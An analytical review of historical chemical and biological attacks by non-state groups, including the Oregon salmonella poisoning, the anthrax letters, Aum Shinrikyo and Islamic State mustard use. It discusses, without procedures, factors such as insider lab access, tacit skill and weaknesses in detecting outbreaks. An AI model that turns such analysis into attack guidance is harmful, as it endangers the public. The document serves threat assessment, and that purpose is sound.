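Most of what researchers know about attacks with infectious agents comes from three American cases. A cult contaminated restaurants in Oregon in 1984, someone poisoned the staff of a Texas hospital laboratory in 1996, and someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001. In total, 785 people fell ill and five of them died, all from anthrax.

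### The Dalles, Oregon, 1984

In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh set up a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and were soon fighting the county over permission to build. Two of the three seats on the county's governing commission were up for election in November 1984, and the commune's leaders hoped to win them by making many other residents too ill to vote. That September they tested the plan in The Dalles, the county's main town, by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning.

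Török and colleagues (1997), in *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, counted 751 people who fell ill with salmonella in two waves between early September and early October. Nobody died. The town had roughly 10,000 residents, so the cases equaled about 7 percent of its population, though some victims were probably passing through.

Most of the cases came from ten restaurants, and investigators soon traced the infections to salad bars. Eight of the ten restaurants had one, compared with three of the other 27 in town. But the contaminated foods differed between restaurants, and investigators found no supplier, ingredient or water source that all ten shared. Some kitchen staff were ill too, and state health officials provisionally blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. Some residents suspected the cult, and a local congressman accused it in a House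 of Representatives speech in early 1985, but he had no proof.

As the commune fell apart in September 1985, a year after the outbreak, several of its leaders fled, and Rajneesh publicly accused them of crimes that included the poisoning. Investigators then searched the commune's medical laboratory and found a strain of salmonella that they could not distinguish from the outbreak strain. Two of the leaders later pleaded guilty.

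The attack did not win the cult control of the county in the election, and the cult never carried out the larger poisoning it had planned for election day. Making people ill had not required much expertise, however. The commune ran its own clinic, which had a nurse in charge and a laboratory that could lawfully keep the bacterium.

### A hospital laboratory in Dallas, 1996

Kolavic, Kimura and colleagues (1997) describe a much smaller poisoning in *Outbreak of Shigella dysenteriae Type 2 Among Laboratory Workers*, published in the same journal issue as the Oregon paper. Twelve employees of a large Texas medical centre developed severe diarrhoea between 29 October and 1 November 1996 after eating muffins and doughnuts that somebody had left in their break room. None of them died.

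The bacterium, which causes dysentery, is rare in the United States, but the laboratory kept a reference culture of it in a freezer, and someone appeared to have disturbed it. Kolavic and colleagues thought the culprit was most likely someone who had access to both the freezer and the locked break room and knew how to work with the organism. That fits an employee far better than an intruder. A court later convicted a technician who worked there, but her motive never became clear.

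Afterwards the medical centre locked the freezer, so that staff needed a supervisor to open it, and labelled the cultures with numbers instead of the names of microorganisms. Until then, anyone who worked in the laboratory could have found the culture by reading the label.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went to American news organisations and two US senators. The usual count is 22 cases, five of them fatal. Alakpa and Collins (2015), in *The possibility of a human-borne with bioagent (HBBA) terrorist*, divide these into 11 lung infections and 11 skin infections. They also mention another skin infection at a Texas laboratory in March 2002, which most counts leave out. Their paper is a small survey of soldiers and takes its case numbers from a military medical textbook, but they match the standard figures. *Existential Risk and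 Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives 17 infections and five deaths, but 17 is probably the number of survivors rather than the total.

None of the people named on the known envelopes died. Two of the dead were postal workers, and investigators never found out how two others were exposed to the spores. The notes suggest that the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The earlier ones told the reader to take penicillin, and the later ones said the powder was anthrax.

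The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so he was never tried. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010. It theorised that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and expected an anthrax scare to revive support for it.

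The scientific part of the case relied on genetics. The spores belonged to a strain called Ames, which a limited number of laboratories held, and the letters contained a mixture of mutants. The FBI tested more than a thousand samples of the strain from those laboratories for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and all eight traced back to a single flask in Ivins's charge. Others also had access to the flask, so the FBI used other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, to rule out his colleagues.

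At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work and published its findings in 2011. It agreed that the strain was Ames. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but not proof of it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The council concluded that nobody could establish the origin of the spores from the science alone. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, since it had not reviewed the rest of the police evidence.

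The council also could not say how much skill the sender needed, because nobody knows how the sender prepared the spores. The physical evidence doesn't show whether such an attack is hard or easy for one person, although people often cite the letters as evidence of one or the other. If Ivins was the sender, the letters show only that a specialist with decades of experience could do it. If he was not, the strain still suggests someone with access to one of a small number of laboratories.

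### Access, training and motive

Carus studied a much larger set of cases, most of which involved no biological agent. He confirmed 56 of 82 alleged criminal cases and 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases. In another 113 cases, 97 of which he confirmed, he could not tell what kind of perpetrator was responsible. Nearly all of those 97 were anthrax hoaxes, and he expected most to turn out to be criminal cases.

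Somebody used an agent in only 21 of the 180 confirmed cases, or about 12 percent. The rest were mainly threats, hoaxes, and cases in which people acquired or wanted an agent but never used it. Criminals used an agent in 29 percent of their cases and terrorists in 19 percent, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

Carus also found that attackers often chose agents that would be of little or no use in a war. The attackers in Oregon and Dallas, for example, used Salmonella and the dysentery bacterium, respectively, which their own laboratories could supply. He concluded that lists of the agents that interested state weapons programmes are a poor guide to what a criminal or terrorist will use. Anthrax is an exception, since several states developed it as a weapon, but the 2001 sender probably also used what was at hand, in a laboratory working on anthrax vaccines.

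People with medical or laboratory training were involved in all three cases, if the FBI was right about Ivins. START's database of individual perpetrators, which covers all CBRN agents and includes criminals, weakly supports a wider pattern. Binder reports that medicine (including pharmacology) is the most common field among those whose field of study or work is known. But the database gives the level of education for only 148 of its 541 people, and reporters are probably more likely to mention a suspect's training when it is relevant to the crime. Overall, Binder judges that CBRN perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

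The attackers in all three cases also seem to have had limited aims. The Oregon cult wanted people to stay at home on one particular day, the Dallas poisoner made a group of colleagues ill, and the anthrax sender told people what they had received. None of them seems to have been trying to start an epidemic, and none did. Salmonella and the dysentery bacterium, unlike anthrax, can spread between people, mostly through poor hygiene. Infected kitchen workers in Oregon may have passed on some of the illness by contaminating food, but it spread no further. These attacks therefore provide very little evidence about how likely an attempt to cause an epidemic would be to succeed.

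Binder draws a stronger conclusion from START's data, that sophisticated biological work is "extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders". The record clearly supports "extremely uncommon", but the rest of the claim is harder to check, partly because he does not define "sophisticated" or name the cases he means.

START's own database of criminal events is not much help. About 29 of its 71 events involved a biological agent, and in every one the perpetrator used or planned to use a toxin, usually ricin, rather than an infectious agent. The database also starts in 2005, so it omits the Dallas poisoning, which fits the claim well.

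The anthrax letters are the most important test, because they are the only one of the three attacks that killed anyone. If the FBI was right, the sender was an insider. Whether he was a criminal rather than a terrorist depends on his motive. If he wanted to save a vaccine programme, his motive was professional or personal, which would make the letters a crime and Binder's best example. But the letters contained political and religious slogans, and two of the targets were senators. Papagiotas and Shannon class the attack as terrorism by an individual in *Suspected Intentional Use Of Biologic And Toxic Agents*, a chapter of a manual for outbreak investigators. If they are right, the attack contradicts Binder's claim.

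Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer exception. The cult's biological programme was ideological and involved trained scientists, although it is not known to have made anyone ill. Binder's phrase "limited to criminal activity" is therefore too strong if it covers attempts as well as successes.

In Dallas, and probably in the anthrax case, the attacker was an insider who worked in a laboratory that already held the organism. The Oregon cult owned its laboratory, so it had no employer or supervisor to deceive. Owning a laboratory was enough for a common bacterium like salmonella. We should be more cautious about extending the insider pattern to common organisms than to rare or closely held ones.

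### Outbreaks that nobody recognises as attacks

Investigators took a year to recognise that the Oregon outbreak was an attack, even though epidemiologists studied it closely. Papagiotas and Shannon explain that this can happen because many disease-causing organisms occur naturally, so health officials presume an outbreak is unintentional until somebody proves otherwise. Many officials announce that an illness is "not bioterrorism" before anyone knows how people were exposed. In the United States, the FBI is responsible for determining intent, but it may not hear about an outbreak unless health officials report it.

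The presumption is reasonable, because almost all outbreaks are natural. To catch the exceptions, Papagiotas and Shannon list warning signs that should prompt a call to the police. The signs include a large number of unexplained illnesses, an unexplained rise in a local disease, and a disease in an unusual form, such as anthrax in the lungs rather than on the skin.

These signs would have worked much better in some of the three cases than in others. Anthrax of the lungs is so rare that the first diagnosis, in Florida on 4 October 2001, immediately drew national attention. But officials at first suggested that the patient had caught it naturally, and doctors had already missed several cases of skin anthrax among people at New York news organisations. In Dallas, the rarity of the bacterium led investigators to the freezer. In Oregon, the main warning sign was the size of the outbreak, which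 officials thought they could explain.

If the commune had not collapsed, the Oregon outbreak might still be recorded as an unusually large case of food poisoning. Attackers who announce themselves, as the anthrax sender did, are easier to notice, but hardly any of the bioterrorists in Carus's survey did so. A small deliberate outbreak of a common illness would probably never enter a database if no one confessed.

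If the attacks missing from the GTD were small, the database understates how often biological attacks happen and overstates how much harm a typical one does, but its total for harm is roughly right. The GTD records 31 biological attacks with 806 injuries. Suppose, hypothetically, that it missed another 30 attacks that each made five people ill. The true number of attacks would be almost twice as high, but the number of injuries would be only 19 percent higher, and the average would fall from 26 to about 16 injuries per attack.

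One missed attack as large as Oregon's would nearly double the injury count. Investigators could miss one that large, since in Oregon they noticed the outbreak but got its cause wrong. Deaths are harder to overlook. If 50 people in a small town had died, the police would probably have pursued the case much harder. The death counts are therefore more reliable than the counts of people made ill.

Most of the missing cases are probably crimes rather than terrorism. A poisoner with a private grudge is not trying to publicise a cause. Papagiotas and Shannon note that biocrimes usually target a particular person or group, which limits the number of victims. The 24 biocrimes in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* killed one person in total. If a similar poisoning made only one family ill, their doctor would have little reason to suspect a crime.

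## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made several releases of what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, so the releases were not recognised as attacks. They came to light only after March 1995, when the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and police raided the group.

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive non-state programme discovered so far. The cult also had money, scientists and about five years to work, so it is the best test case we have for how far such a group can get.

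Much of what outsiders know about the programmes comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with, and letters from, former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. A revised edition followed in 2012, in English and Japanese (as *オウム真理教*).

### Money, staff and legal protection

Shoko Asahara founded the group as a small yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and, according to Bleek, about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Members who took monastic vows gave the cult everything they owned. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion and lists offices in Bonn, Sri Lanka, New York and Moscow. The cult owned about two dozen properties in Japan and a Russian military helicopter.

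In 1989 Aum applied to the Tokyo government for recognition as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Officials refused at first because parents had complained that the cult was taking in their children. Members then harassed the officials and threatened to sue the governor, and the government gave way and recognised Aum that August.

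By then senior members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave. In November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Relatives found a cult badge in the lawyer's home, but the police did not visit the cult until 16 days after the murders, when Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany.

Aum's scientific staff was less impressive than its finances. Danzig and colleagues profile six leaders of the weapons work. Hideo Murai, who headed the cult's science ministry, had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, had trained in veterinary medicine and then in virology. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, helped with both programmes and had been a junior doctor for about a year when he joined the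 cult full-time.

Aum put less into its weapons than the often-cited figures of a billion dollars and 10,000 members suggest. Bleek writes of millions of dollars spent on unconventional weapons, not hundreds of millions. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and ordinary members who worked in the production buildings often did not know what they were making. The case is therefore evidence of what a small, well-funded team can do in about five years, and much weaker evidence of what a billion dollars could buy if spent well.

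### Biological releases that harmed nobody

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all 25 lost. Asahara got 1,783 votes out of about half a million. He decided that ordinary people were not worth saving and ordered his scientists to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent nerve poison made by a bacterium.

Within months the cult was spraying liquid from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Asahara had meanwhile called his followers to a southern island to escape a disaster he said was coming, and about 1,000 went. No disaster came, but many took vows while there.

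The cult had good reason to doubt that the liquid was toxic before using it. Nakagawa tested it on two or three thousand mice and found no toxic effect, though some mice died and he thought the result ambiguous. One member slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of the liquid. Their estimate relies on members' memories, and no written records have turned up.

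That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the leaders expected a raid and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992.

In 1993 the cult turned to anthrax. It sprayed a foul-smelling liquid from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential part of Tokyo, and later from a truck. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people fell ill, including the members who accidentally breathed it in. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult also went back to botulinum and used it against individuals and a subway station, again without effect.

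Bleek reports that Asahara came to think American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin from a truck in a residential area of Matsumoto, in central Japan, partly to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. The police at first suspected a local resident who had reported the attack.

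Seven people died at the time, and an eighth died in 2008. Counts of the injured vary with who is included. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of emergency care, cites 272 people treated on the day, including eight rescuers. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* puts the number affected at about 600.

Nine months later, on 20 March 1995, members released sarin in five subway cars on three lines during the Tokyo rush hour. The toll now stands at 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, according to the Jiji news agency's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). One of the dead, Sachiko Asakawa, was paralysed in the attack and died in 2020 after her brother had looked after her for 25 years (ETtoday, *東京地鐵沙林毒氣事件31週年 副站長遺孀：憤怒至今無法平息*, 2026).

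Most of those 6,000 were not badly poisoned. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) breaks down the first count into 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical care. The severe and moderate cases total 1,034, close to the figure START seems to use.

| | Matsumoto, 1994 | Tokyo, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, first count | 7 | 12 |
| Deaths, current count | 8 | 14 |
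| Severely injured | No comparable figure | 54 |
| Moderately affected | No comparable figure | 980 |
| Broadest count of people affected | About 600 | More than 6,000 |

By the first count, 66 people died or suffered severe injuries in Tokyo. The best-known chemical terrorist attack in history is therefore only slightly above the 50-person threshold in the Californian and New York AI laws, though a reader who saw "6,000 injured" would think the attack far exceeded it.

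Of the 920 survivors whom three Tokyo hospitals treated on the day of the attack, 164 were medical staff or rescuers. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) analysed annual questionnaires from 2000 to 2009 and found lasting physical and psychological symptoms. In a recent survey of 323 people by a support group, 26 percent of survivors said they still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, according to Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026). People who still have symptoms are probably more likely to stay in touch with a support group, so the share among all 6,000 survivors may be lower.

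### Why chemistry got further than biology

The simplest explanation for the biological failure is that the cult never had a dangerous organism. Bleek thinks this is the most likely reason for both the botulinum and the anthrax failures, and Leitenberg is sure of it in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018). But Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, because several other problems would have stopped the cult even if it had obtained a dangerous organism. It would probably have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting its own members, and spread the material in a form that could harm many people.

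Staffing explains some of the difference between the programmes. Endo had trained with viruses, but the cult asked him to work with bacteria, and he lacked the practical skill, or tacit knowledge, that this required. Tsuchiya had the tacit knowledge his chemical work required. At the launch of the 2011 report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Danzig said that biology needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

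Tin and colleagues infer from Tsuchiya's degree that simple chemical weapons may need no more than college or master's-level chemistry. That is true of the knowledge required, but Tsuchiya also had a laboratory, generous funding and years in which nobody inspected his work. His case therefore does not show that a chemist with the same degree could do as much in a rented garage.

Management made the biological programme worse. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum kept the sensitive work within a small circle of leaders, which protected the secret but cut the programmes off from people with the right skills. Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund projects, but it also left technical decisions to people who could not judge them. This may be why the cult released a liquid that its own tests had shown to be harmless. The leaders were also easily distracted. Members went to Serbia to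 search Nikola Tesla's papers for plans for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium.

The chemical programme had the same managers as the biological programme and many of the same problems, including repeated accidents, so it only partly succeeded. The cult built a large sarin plant, but it never produced any. The first edition of the study said the plant had made a small amount, and the second edition withdrew that claim. All the sarin came from laboratory work, and Leitenberg says the cult made the subway batch in a hurry. The cult also made small amounts of several other chemical agents. Bleek writes that all its attempts to assassinate people with these agents failed, but Japanese courts found that members killed a man with VX in December 1994.

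### Reassurance or warning

Leitenberg argues that a group needs a dangerous organism and people competent to work with it, and that Aum had neither. He thinks al-Qaeda's biological project in Afghanistan failed for the same two reasons, and in 2018 he rated the threat from non-state groups as "very low". Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, similarly notes that the group failed despite "impressive resources". On this argument, poorer groups under closer watch are unlikely to do better than a cult that had money, scientists and an indulgent police force but could not make one person ill with biological weapons.

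Danzig and colleagues see a warning in the same history. Aum failed repeatedly before it succeeded, and even its successes involved many failures, but it kept going. They think the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed. Nakagawa told them that within a few more years the cult would have been mass-producing chemical weapons. On this view, Aum's mistakes were particular to Aum, and a group that made fewer of them or had more time could do much more harm, a risk Danzig compared to Russian roulette.

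The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether Aum's mistakes were bad luck or ones that any such group would make. Danzig's own findings give the sceptics some support, because he and his colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill, and other leaders to distort technical work as Asahara did. If they are right, a better-run group is possible, but we should not normally expect one.

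The two readings also rely on different programmes. Most of the evidence that persistence leads to success comes from the cult's work on sarin, which went from nothing to two mass-casualty attacks. "They came close" is a fair description of that work but a poor one of the biological programme, which made no similar progress. Its releases in 1993 did no more harm than those in 1990, and nothing suggests that the next ones would have worked.

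Nakagawa's forecast also calls for some caution, because he was a doctor judging an engineering problem from prison nearly two decades later, and the plant he had in mind had never worked. He was right that time mattered, though. The subway attack came just before an expected police raid, and in 1990 fear of a raid had led the cult to shut down both programmes. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even half-hearted policing held the cult back considerably. The case is therefore less reassuring than it first looks, because some of the failure was due to the police rather than to the difficulty of the science. But the importance of policing also makes the case less alarming, since most groups that commit murder get more attention from the police than Aum did.

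Tucker writes in *Toxic Terror* that the subway attack showed that sophisticated terrorists could acquire chemical weapons, but that it probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. The 2004 Madrid train bombings, which also hit morning rush-hour commuters, killed about 190 people.

### How much one case can support

Aum showed that a non-state group can make a nerve agent and use it in a city, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate. If half of all biological programmes like Aum's would succeed, the first one tried would still fail half the time, so Aum's single failure does little to distinguish a success rate of 50 percent from one of 5 percent. The details of the case make a low rate more plausible, above all Bleek's point that the cult faced several obstacles and would have had to overcome every one of them.

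The evidence is weaker for the biological programme than for the chemical one. Japanese investigators concentrated on sarin because they needed evidence for the trials. Danzig's team could not interview Endo, because he was unwilling to talk and the rules for death-row prisoners prevented access to him. Their account of his programme therefore comes largely from interviews with colleagues, which lasted an hour or less and could not be recorded. Japan executed Asahara and 12 other members in 2018, including Endo, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa, so researchers can no longer interview them.

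Aum was also unusual in wanting to bring about the end of the world and in how much patience the authorities showed it. Forecasts for ordinary terrorist groups should not assume either condition.

Aum's failures can also distort the statistics. Danzig and colleagues count six biological targets and eleven chemical ones before the subway attack. If START counts the biological ones in the same way, Aum accounts for about a fifth of the 28 biological attacks in START's database. Because the same few people released material that was probably harmless every time, counting the six as separate tests of whether bioterrorism works makes the record of failure look longer than it is.

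Aum probably accounts for a larger share of the injuries in START's database than of the attacks or deaths. Binder lists 27 attacks by cults of any kind, so Aum was responsible for less than a tenth of START's 284 attacks. Its sarin and VX killed about 23 people, roughly 4 percent of the 546 deaths. Its share of the 5,845 injuries is probably between a fifth and a third, given the low figure that START appears to use for Tokyo. If START used the Japanese count of more than 6,000, Aum's share would be more than half.

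With the GTD's higher injury count for Tokyo, the attack accounts for 39 percent of all injuries from chemical and biological attacks in the database up to 2018, but only about 1 percent of the deaths. The GTD's deadliest chemical attack, with 200 dead, was also carried out by a cult. In March 2000, leaders of a Ugandan doomsday movement killed their followers, some by poison and many in a church fire, so it is unclear how many of the 200 died from a chemical.

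## Chemical weapons in insurgencies

Insurgents who control a town can work on chemical weapons more openly than Aum Shinrikyo, which had to hide its work even from a lenient police force, and they may have captured a factory that stores chlorine. Binder gives this as one reason to study insurgents separately from terrorists. Insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base, so they may be able to develop better weapons. They also use chemicals for different ends, such as delaying an enemy advance, which can succeed without killing anyone.

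Binder counts 122 attacks amid insurgencies, based on where and when each attack happened, regardless of the target. They took place in Iraq, Afghanistan, Cambodia, Russia, Sri Lanka, Colombia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. He gives totals for the first seven countries, which add up to 117. Türkiye and Ukraine are not in his top ten, so they had at most nine each. At least 104 of the 117 attacks must therefore be in his insurgent category. That leaves at most 13 exclusions, too few to cover all the bombings of Iraqi civilians, so the category must include some of those bombings.

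### The Tamil Tigers at Kiran, 1990

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka until the government defeated them in 2009. In June 1990, about 300 of them were besieging 60 soldiers in an army camp at Kiran, in the east of the island, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chemical Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors in Combat* (2026). The Tigers took drums of chlorine from a nearby paper mill and let the wind carry the gas into the camp. Some soldiers passed out, and others breathed through wet shirts. Then the wind changed, and a relief column arrived about four hours after the gas attack.

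Hoffman (2000, *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*) visited the ruined camp at Kiran in 1997, saw the drums still outside it, and interviewed more than a dozen Sri Lankan officers, officials and captured Tigers. He found that no soldier had died, the assault had failed, and the gas had probably blown back over the attackers. IDSA (2011), an Indian defence institute, calls Tiger chemical use very difficult to verify. But it relies on media reports for Kiran and puts the camp in the wrong district, so Hoffman's visit is better evidence.

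Hoffman suggests several reasons why the Tigers did not use gas regularly. In 1990 they were short of imported arms and were improvising, but they later had plenty. The camp was isolated, so the gas threatened few civilians, whereas using it elsewhere might have reduced their support among Tamils. The gas had also not worked, except perhaps as propaganda. The Tigers reportedly announced the attack over a radio network that they knew the army monitored, to frighten other garrisons.

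Small Wars Journal finds no significant chemical use by the Tigers after Kiran. Binder lists nine attacks in Sri Lanka since 1990, so the others were probably either minor or unproven allegations by the army.

### Chlorine truck bombs in Iraq, 2006 and 2007

Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine mostly against civilians. In a 2018 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Binder and two other START researchers count about 20 vehicle bombs carrying chlorine between October 2006 and June 2007. The bombs hit homes, markets and other public places, and in one case American troops. The largest attacks came in March 2007 in Fallujah and Ramadi, where one incident exposed as many as 300 civilians. According to press reports, those bombings killed two people and sickened hundreds.

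The explosives in the chlorine bombs caused most of the deaths. Columb Strack, an analyst at the defence-intelligence company Jane's, writes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) that chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than explosives alone. Heat and blast weakened the gas, which was not especially toxic to begin with.

Binder and his colleagues think the group was learning, since its early bombs burned much of the chlorine and the later ones exposed far more people. But the campaign stopped within months, possibly because supplies ran out. The Iraqi government seems to have suspended chlorine shipments, and a cholera epidemic that year may have been partly due to the lack of chlorine for treating water. The American troop surge and the revolt of Sunni tribes in Anbar province may also have made it harder for the group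 to operate. Strack points to the arrest of a key leader and adds that the chlorine attacks had drawn American forces' attention to the people behind them.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq remained nearly as dangerous without chlorine. In August 2007, ordinary truck bombs killed several hundred Yazidis in northern Iraq, an attack American commanders blamed on the group.

### The Islamic State, 2014 to 2017

Nobody knows how many chemical attacks the Islamic State made after it grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) lists 76, of which 28 involved chlorine and 17 involved sulfur mustard, a blistering agent first used in World War I. It does not specify the agent in the other 31. Binder and his colleagues found possibly 37 attacks. UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq, reports a large attack on the town of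 Taza Khurmatu and at least 12 other possible attacks.

| Count | Area | Attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHS Markit | Iraq and Syria | 76 | Local news and social media, much of it unverified |
| Binder and colleagues | Iraq and Syria | About 37 | Three sets of incident data, many reports weak |
| UNITAD | Iraq | 13 or more, most of them only possible | Criminal investigation |

Binder's later country totals fit the middle figure best. They include 51 attacks in Iraq and Syria since 1990, or about 31 without the roughly 20 by al-Qaeda in Iraq. Reports of mustard are generally more reliable than reports of chlorine because mustard leaves specific traces in blood and soil that laboratories can test for.

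Binder and his colleagues found enough evidence to attribute only one death and 39 probable injuries to mustard. A child died at Marea, Syria, in August 2015, and 35 of the injuries came from one attack on Kurdish soldiers in Iraq that month. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, held the Islamic State responsible for the Marea attack. Tests showed that the mustard used there was made by a different process from the one Saddam Hussein's government had used, so the group had probably made it rather than found an old stockpile.

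Those figures leave out attacks with imprecise casualty reports, including the one on Taza Khurmatu in March 2016. News reports at the time said a three-year-old girl had died and several hundred people had needed treatment. In December 2021, UNITAD put the number of victims of all the group's chemical attacks at more than 3,000, according to the American Society of International Law.

UNITAD's figure of 3,000 victims is hard to reconcile with START's data. The injury rate that Tin and colleagues give for Iraq implies that all groups combined have injured at most about 2,400 people there since 1990. Either START is missing many injuries, or UNITAD's victims include people whom the gas reached but did not seriously hurt. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since criminal investigators have reason to count everyone an attack affected.

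UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, authorised chemical weapons and approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them. He personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu, in which his forces fired 42 projectiles, to cause as many casualties as possible. Propaganda was a poor guide to the leaders' intentions. After finding no mention of chemical weapons in more than 80 issues of Islamic State magazines, even those published within a week of an attack, Binder and his colleagues suspected in 2018 that support at the top was lukewarm. The group may also have tried to use chemical weapons in Baghdad, where UNITAD lists four attempts that the authorities may have stopped in the summer of 2016.

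In July 2016, a single Islamic State truck bomb killed about 300 people in a Baghdad shopping district, more than half as many as all 546 CBRN deaths in START's database.

### What territory, industry and time changed

Militants in Iraq had experimented with chemicals for years before the Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, but had produced only crude weapons. About a year later, the group was firing mortar shells filled with mustard agent. Strack attributes this progress to secure territory, Mosul's laboratory equipment and easy access to industrial chemicals. The Arms Control Association reports that the group took over the laboratories at the University of Mosul. The group also held a large sulfur works nearby, along with water-treatment and fertiliser plants.

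The Islamic State's chemical weapons staff included foreigners with technical training and Iraqis who had worked on weapons for earlier groups. A few may have served in Saddam Hussein's chemical programme, though Strack thinks they were probably junior. The group's mustard was low grade, and there is no public evidence that it made a nerve agent, whereas Aum Shinrikyo made two without holding territory. Controlling a city seems to have helped the Islamic State more with supplies and delivery than with difficult chemistry.

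Holding territory also made the programme easier to find and cut off. In February 2016 American forces captured one of its leading figures, and what he told them led to airstrikes on its sites. Iraqi troops isolated Mosul late that year, and the last recorded chemical attack in Syria came in January 2017, after 13 in the previous six months. Strack, writing in October 2017, found no attacks anywhere since Mosul fell in the middle of that year.

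Casualties stayed low partly because the agents were weak and the group mostly used them outdoors, often against soldiers who could take countermeasures. Some attacks, such as those in Mosul, were also meant to make advancing troops stop and protect themselves rather than to kill them. Strack judges that chemical shells were no deadlier than ordinary ones, and that by early 2017 small drones dropping explosives had much the same effect with less effort.

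Binder concludes that insurgents' chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. The three cases fit this trend, moving from chlorine released from drums into the wind, to chlorine bombs, to home-made mustard fired in shells. But the move to mustard depended on one group holding one city, and it did not increase deaths. Binder and his colleagues saw no improvement in the Islamic State's delivery methods during its campaign, whereas Strack sees a clear advance in mid-2015, when the group began firing mustard in shells and rockets.

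Insurgents have shown much less interest in biological weapons. Binder describes their interest as exploratory and attributes this to limited technical resources and perhaps to doubts that such weapons were worth the effort. Even the Islamic State's interest was exploratory, although it had access to a university's laboratories. According to UN News, it looked into acquiring anthrax and tested ricin on people, but investigators have found no evidence that it used a biological agent in an attack.

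### Would more wars mean more catastrophic terrorism?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that they probably would. The paper examines how more civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly, combined with more capable AI, would affect the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed and the harm each successful attack causes.

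Their argument most specific to war is that fighters gain tacit knowledge in combat and take it elsewhere. This should, they argue, help attacks succeed but not cause more attempts, because training does not give anyone a motive. They also expect AI to help attackers plan and, less certainly, to help groups coordinate. As they acknowledge, those two effects depend mainly on progress in AI, and wars add more experienced and radicalised people who could use it.

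They call a rise in expected harm "likely or probable", which means a 55 to 75 percent chance on the British intelligence scale they use. This judgement covers only the direction of change, so even a tiny increase would make it correct.

Their evidence that skills spread from war zones is mostly about drones. Mexican cartels' drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this growth came before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. None of the transfers they document involved a chemical or biological weapon. They cite several plots in 2025 whose planners used AI, but find little sign that AI made the attacks more effective. They have no cases of coordination between groups, and they rate their own confidence as low.

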